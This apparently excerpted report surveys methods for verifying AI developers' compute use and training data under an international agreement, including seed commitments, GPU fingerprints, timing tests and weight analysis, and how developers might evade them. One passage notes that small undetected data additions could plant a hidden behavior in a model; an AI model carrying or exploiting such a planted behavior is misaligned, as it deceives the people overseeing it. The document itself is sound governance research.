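DeepSeek probably left the trace in V4 unintentionally, which makes the trace more credible. However, DePue could use only what happened to survive training. A developer that agrees to inspections can keep much fuller records, but it also knows which records the inspectors will read, so they need a way to detect false ones.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, recording the type of chip, the number of GPU-hours, the user, the model and the data. Their example log includes a research job that took 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. They think companies could cheat too easily on a basic version of the log for it to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. In *Verified Compute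 Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants third-party auditors to check such reports, but points out that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to detect undeclared work inside a known data center. The verifier records the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code calculated from data. It changes completely if the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The developer must later show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. A separate check is needed to determine whether the declared work is allowed.

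*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which the developer keeps the full records and the verifier later picks a random sample. The developer enters the sampled records into a secure computer that releases only an answer in an agreed format. A sample of 500 can be enough, because if 1 percent of the records are false, it has less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them.

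### Committing to a seed before training

DePue had to guess each developer's seed, but an agreement could require developers to choose their seeds by a public rule. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes such a rule in its "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a model.

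The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. A dishonest developer could invent a transcript that leaves out forbidden data but still ends at the real model. For example, it could pretend that training began from "random" values that were in fact already close to the finished weights. The seed rule prevents this:

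1. The developer calculates a hash of each item in the dataset, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ.
2. It joins these hashes, adds a 32-bit number *r* of its choice and hashes the result. The seed is therefore *s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*), where *H* is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end.
3. A publicly known generator turns the seed into the model's starting values and the order in which training uses the data.
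4. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the result with the first checkpoint and the reported order.

Changing a single bit of the dataset produces an unrelated seed. The developer can still try about 4.3 billion values of *r*, but this gains it almost nothing. The best of these random starting points would reach about 6.7 sigma, according to the formula for the best wrong guess in DePue's search. In a model with 124 million weights, that is a correlation of only 0.0006 with whatever finished model the developer wants.

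Other tests check that the declared data really produced each checkpoint. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable new text, so each checkpoint should show this advantage on the data used just before it. Choi and colleagues tested the idea on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They could consistently distinguish stretches of training that used all the declared data from ones in which the developer had secretly skipped as little as 5 percent of it. When the verifier samples 1 percent of the data, these tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

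Secretly added data is harder to detect because the verifier does not know what to test for. In the experiments, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount when one stretch of training included 50 percent more text of the same kind, or added computer code equal to 5 percent of the original data. The verifier could then rerun that stretch and compare the results. Smaller additions could go unnoticed, including the few examples a developer might need to plant a hidden behavior.

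Several researchers had already broken an earlier scheme called proof of learning. Choi and colleagues designed their tests to defeat every attack published by then, but do not claim to have proved that no other attack would work. The seed rule does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data does not exist when training begins. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

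Confidentiality is another obstacle. The verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights, which a company is unlikely to hand to a rival government. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes and keeping the full data on a secure cluster. The 2026 designs for recording data center traffic extend this kind of arrangement. They can also expose work that the developer never declared, which a training transcript does not reveal.

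Every chip would produce the same starting values from a seed chosen under this rule, because the proposal uses a public generator whose output depends only on the seed. The values would therefore not identify the hardware. An agreement could instead require PyTorch's chip-dependent routine, but software can imitate any chip's layout. Seed commitments make the training data easier to check but remove the trace that DePue used.

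But they would make published weights more useful for checking a developer's account of its data. Tong and colleagues found that small models' seeds remain identifiable after training. A verifier who already has the seed has to test only that one rather than 6 trillion, so a 5-sigma match would be convincing, even if the seed were long and random. In principle, a researcher with the published weights, the list of hashes and *r* could confirm that the developer had fixed its dataset before training, without seeing any of the data. The match would not show that the developer had used the whole dataset, or that it had used no other data.

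### Recognizing and locating chips

Inspectors can also examine the chips themselves. The table compares four ways of doing this with the analysis of published weights.

| Method | What it identifies | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout in published weights | Class of chip that generated the starting values | The public files | Developers can remove or imitate it |
| GPU fingerprint | An individual chip and a limit on its distance | A measurement before sale and a connection afterward | Untested over time and at scale |
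| Nvidia's monitoring software | The chip and its approximate location | Software on the operator's servers | Operators can decline to install it |
| Timing and memory tests | Whether a chip is busy | Permission to send it tasks | Unknown error rates |
| A model's text answers | Type of chip running the model | Chat access, the same model and reference systems | Fails if the provider's system is proprietary |

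Tee and Happel developed their GPU fingerprint to tell apart chips of the same model. They tested it on 24 rented H200s, all of which would leave the same layout in a model's weights. Their program makes the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) repeatedly add one to a shared counter at the same time, and records the values each SM reads. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the SMs reach the counter, so every chip produces a slightly different record.

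A verifier would measure each chip before it was sold and send it new challenges later. Each challenge contains a seed that changes the race, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The response time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the verifier, because no signal travels faster than light.

Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time from the better match of two runs. Because the sample was small, the true error rate for two runs could still be about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a check of 100,000 chips would produce about 1,500 errors, and a larger pool could also contain more chips that resemble each other.

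Timing is another difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, a signal could travel more than 4,000 kilometers and back in that time. An owner who made the program run faster could use the same margin to move the chip undetected. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprint survives transport and temperature changes, or whether someone could simulate a chip quickly enough to fool the verifier. Because chips must be registered before sale, the method also excludes those already in use unless their owners submit them for measurement.

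Nvidia's own software is closer to widespread use. TechInformed, citing Reuters, describes a program that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which it says uses cryptography to confirm each GPU's integrity.

Customers choose whether to install the software. Tom's Hardware notes that this may limit its value against smuggling, since smugglers would have no reason to install it. An agreement could make the software compulsory, but other governments might not trust location reports from servers run by an American company. An owner who extracted a chip's cryptographic key could also leave a decoy to answer in the chip's place. The risk of key extraction led Tee and Happel to develop their fingerprint.

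### Measuring what a chip is doing

A chip in its declared location could still be doing forbidden work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to detect this without trusting the chip's own usage records. In each, the verifier sends the chip a task and measures how long it takes to answer.

Three of the tasks keep the chip calculating. In one, it solves a puzzle by trying many guesses at once. In another, it completes a series of steps that must be done in order. In the third, it multiplies large tables of numbers, using the same circuits as AI models. If the chip is also secretly running a model, the answers tend to arrive late. These tests work best when they run continuously, but that uses a lot of power and slows legitimate work.

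The fourth test fills much of the chip's memory with random data and then, at an unpredictable time, requires a calculation that depends on the data. An owner who wants to run a large model must move some of the data out to make room. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, moving the data to the server's ordinary memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. The test uses little power but takes up memory that a legitimate user might need, so it would suit chips that an agreement required to stay idle.

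Monfared and colleagues found clear differences in timing, but did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a violation. The AI models they ran alongside the tests were answering prompts, so the experiments do not show whether a verifier could distinguish training from inference. An identical GPU elsewhere could also respond to the tests in place of the chip being checked. Their proposed check of rounding errors can identify the GPU model, but not the individual chip.

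Rounding errors can reveal the type of chip even to an ordinary chatbot user. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An A100, from the generation before Hopper, returns about 0.99999994, while an H100 returns about 0.99999905. Such a difference can change the chatbot's answer when the model gives two words almost equal probability.

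Wimbauer and colleagues sent thousands of prompts to models running on 30 combinations of software and hardware, with three types of GPU. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the method identified the GPU type every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all the components. Chatbots usually add some randomness, and this reduced the average accuracy for GPU type to between 58 and 78 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Accuracy also fell when the models processed a different number of prompts at once, to 68 percent for one of the three models.

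The verifier must know which model is running and have tested it on the same kinds of hardware and software. That is feasible for an open-weight model on standard software, but probably not for a company's private system. The classifier can select only from chips it has data on, and none of the three GPUs was a Blackwell. Even a correct answer identifies the chip running the model now, which may be a different type from the one that trained it.

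### Checking declarations against published weights

If an agreement required developers to declare their chips and seeds, outsiders could use published weights to check the declarations inexpensively. Suppose a developer says it initialized and trained a model on H200s and names the seed. A researcher can regenerate the starting values for the H200's 132 SMs and look for a match in the published weights. If the values for 152 SMs match instead, the declaration is wrong or incomplete.

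A researcher can also check whether the declared chips were enough for the declared training. Suppose the developer of a model the size of K3 declares 30 trillion training tokens and two months on 1,000 GB200s. DePue's formula gives about 4,600 chips for that run, so the declaration cannot be right. The developer cannot hide the discrepancy by understating the model's size, which is visible in the published files. But it could understate both the tokens and the chips, and the researcher would then need training records to detect the lie.

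Hugging Face's survey found few such statements to test today, but an agreement would create many more. Under an agreement, a developer would also raise suspicion by publishing a model that matched no training run in its records.

Governments without large intelligence services could carry out these checks, as could university researchers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes tools that engineers are developing to verify activity inside data centers. Unlike these checks, those tools generally require the operator's cooperation. If groups in several countries obtained the same result from the same public files, a developer would find that result harder to dismiss than an accusation from a single government.

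Models published before an agreement could be particularly useful, because parties would probably begin by declaring the chips they already had. If DeepSeek declared that it had never used Blackwell chips, V4-Flash would be strong evidence against that claim, but the model would be consistent with a declaration that there were no Blackwells in China.

Testing a model whose weights are public raises no serious secrecy concerns. For a private model, the developer could run the test on the kind of secure computer proposed for checking training records and release only the SM count. The verifier would still need assurance that the developer had submitted the model's real weights and not those of another model that would give a more favorable result.

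Imitation is a more serious problem, because a developer that knew about the test could choose starting values that match the layout it had declared. An inspector could prevent this by watching the chips generate the starting values, but an inspector in the data center can identify the chips directly and has little need for the layout.

The largest gap is models that nobody outside the developer sees. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that an agreement would cover most large clusters but could miss small, secret data centers, where the paper's proposed checks on declared chips would not work. Weight analysis would not help there either, because a developer that trained a model in secret would have strong reason to keep the weights private. Finding these sites would require other evidence, such as chip sales records, electricity use, satellite images or informants.

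The tools for checking work inside data centers are not ready for an agreement either. David (in Somerville), a LessWrong writer who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Researchers can already compare weights with developers' declarations, but during a shutdown they would have few new models to examine, so they could mainly test declarations about earlier training runs.
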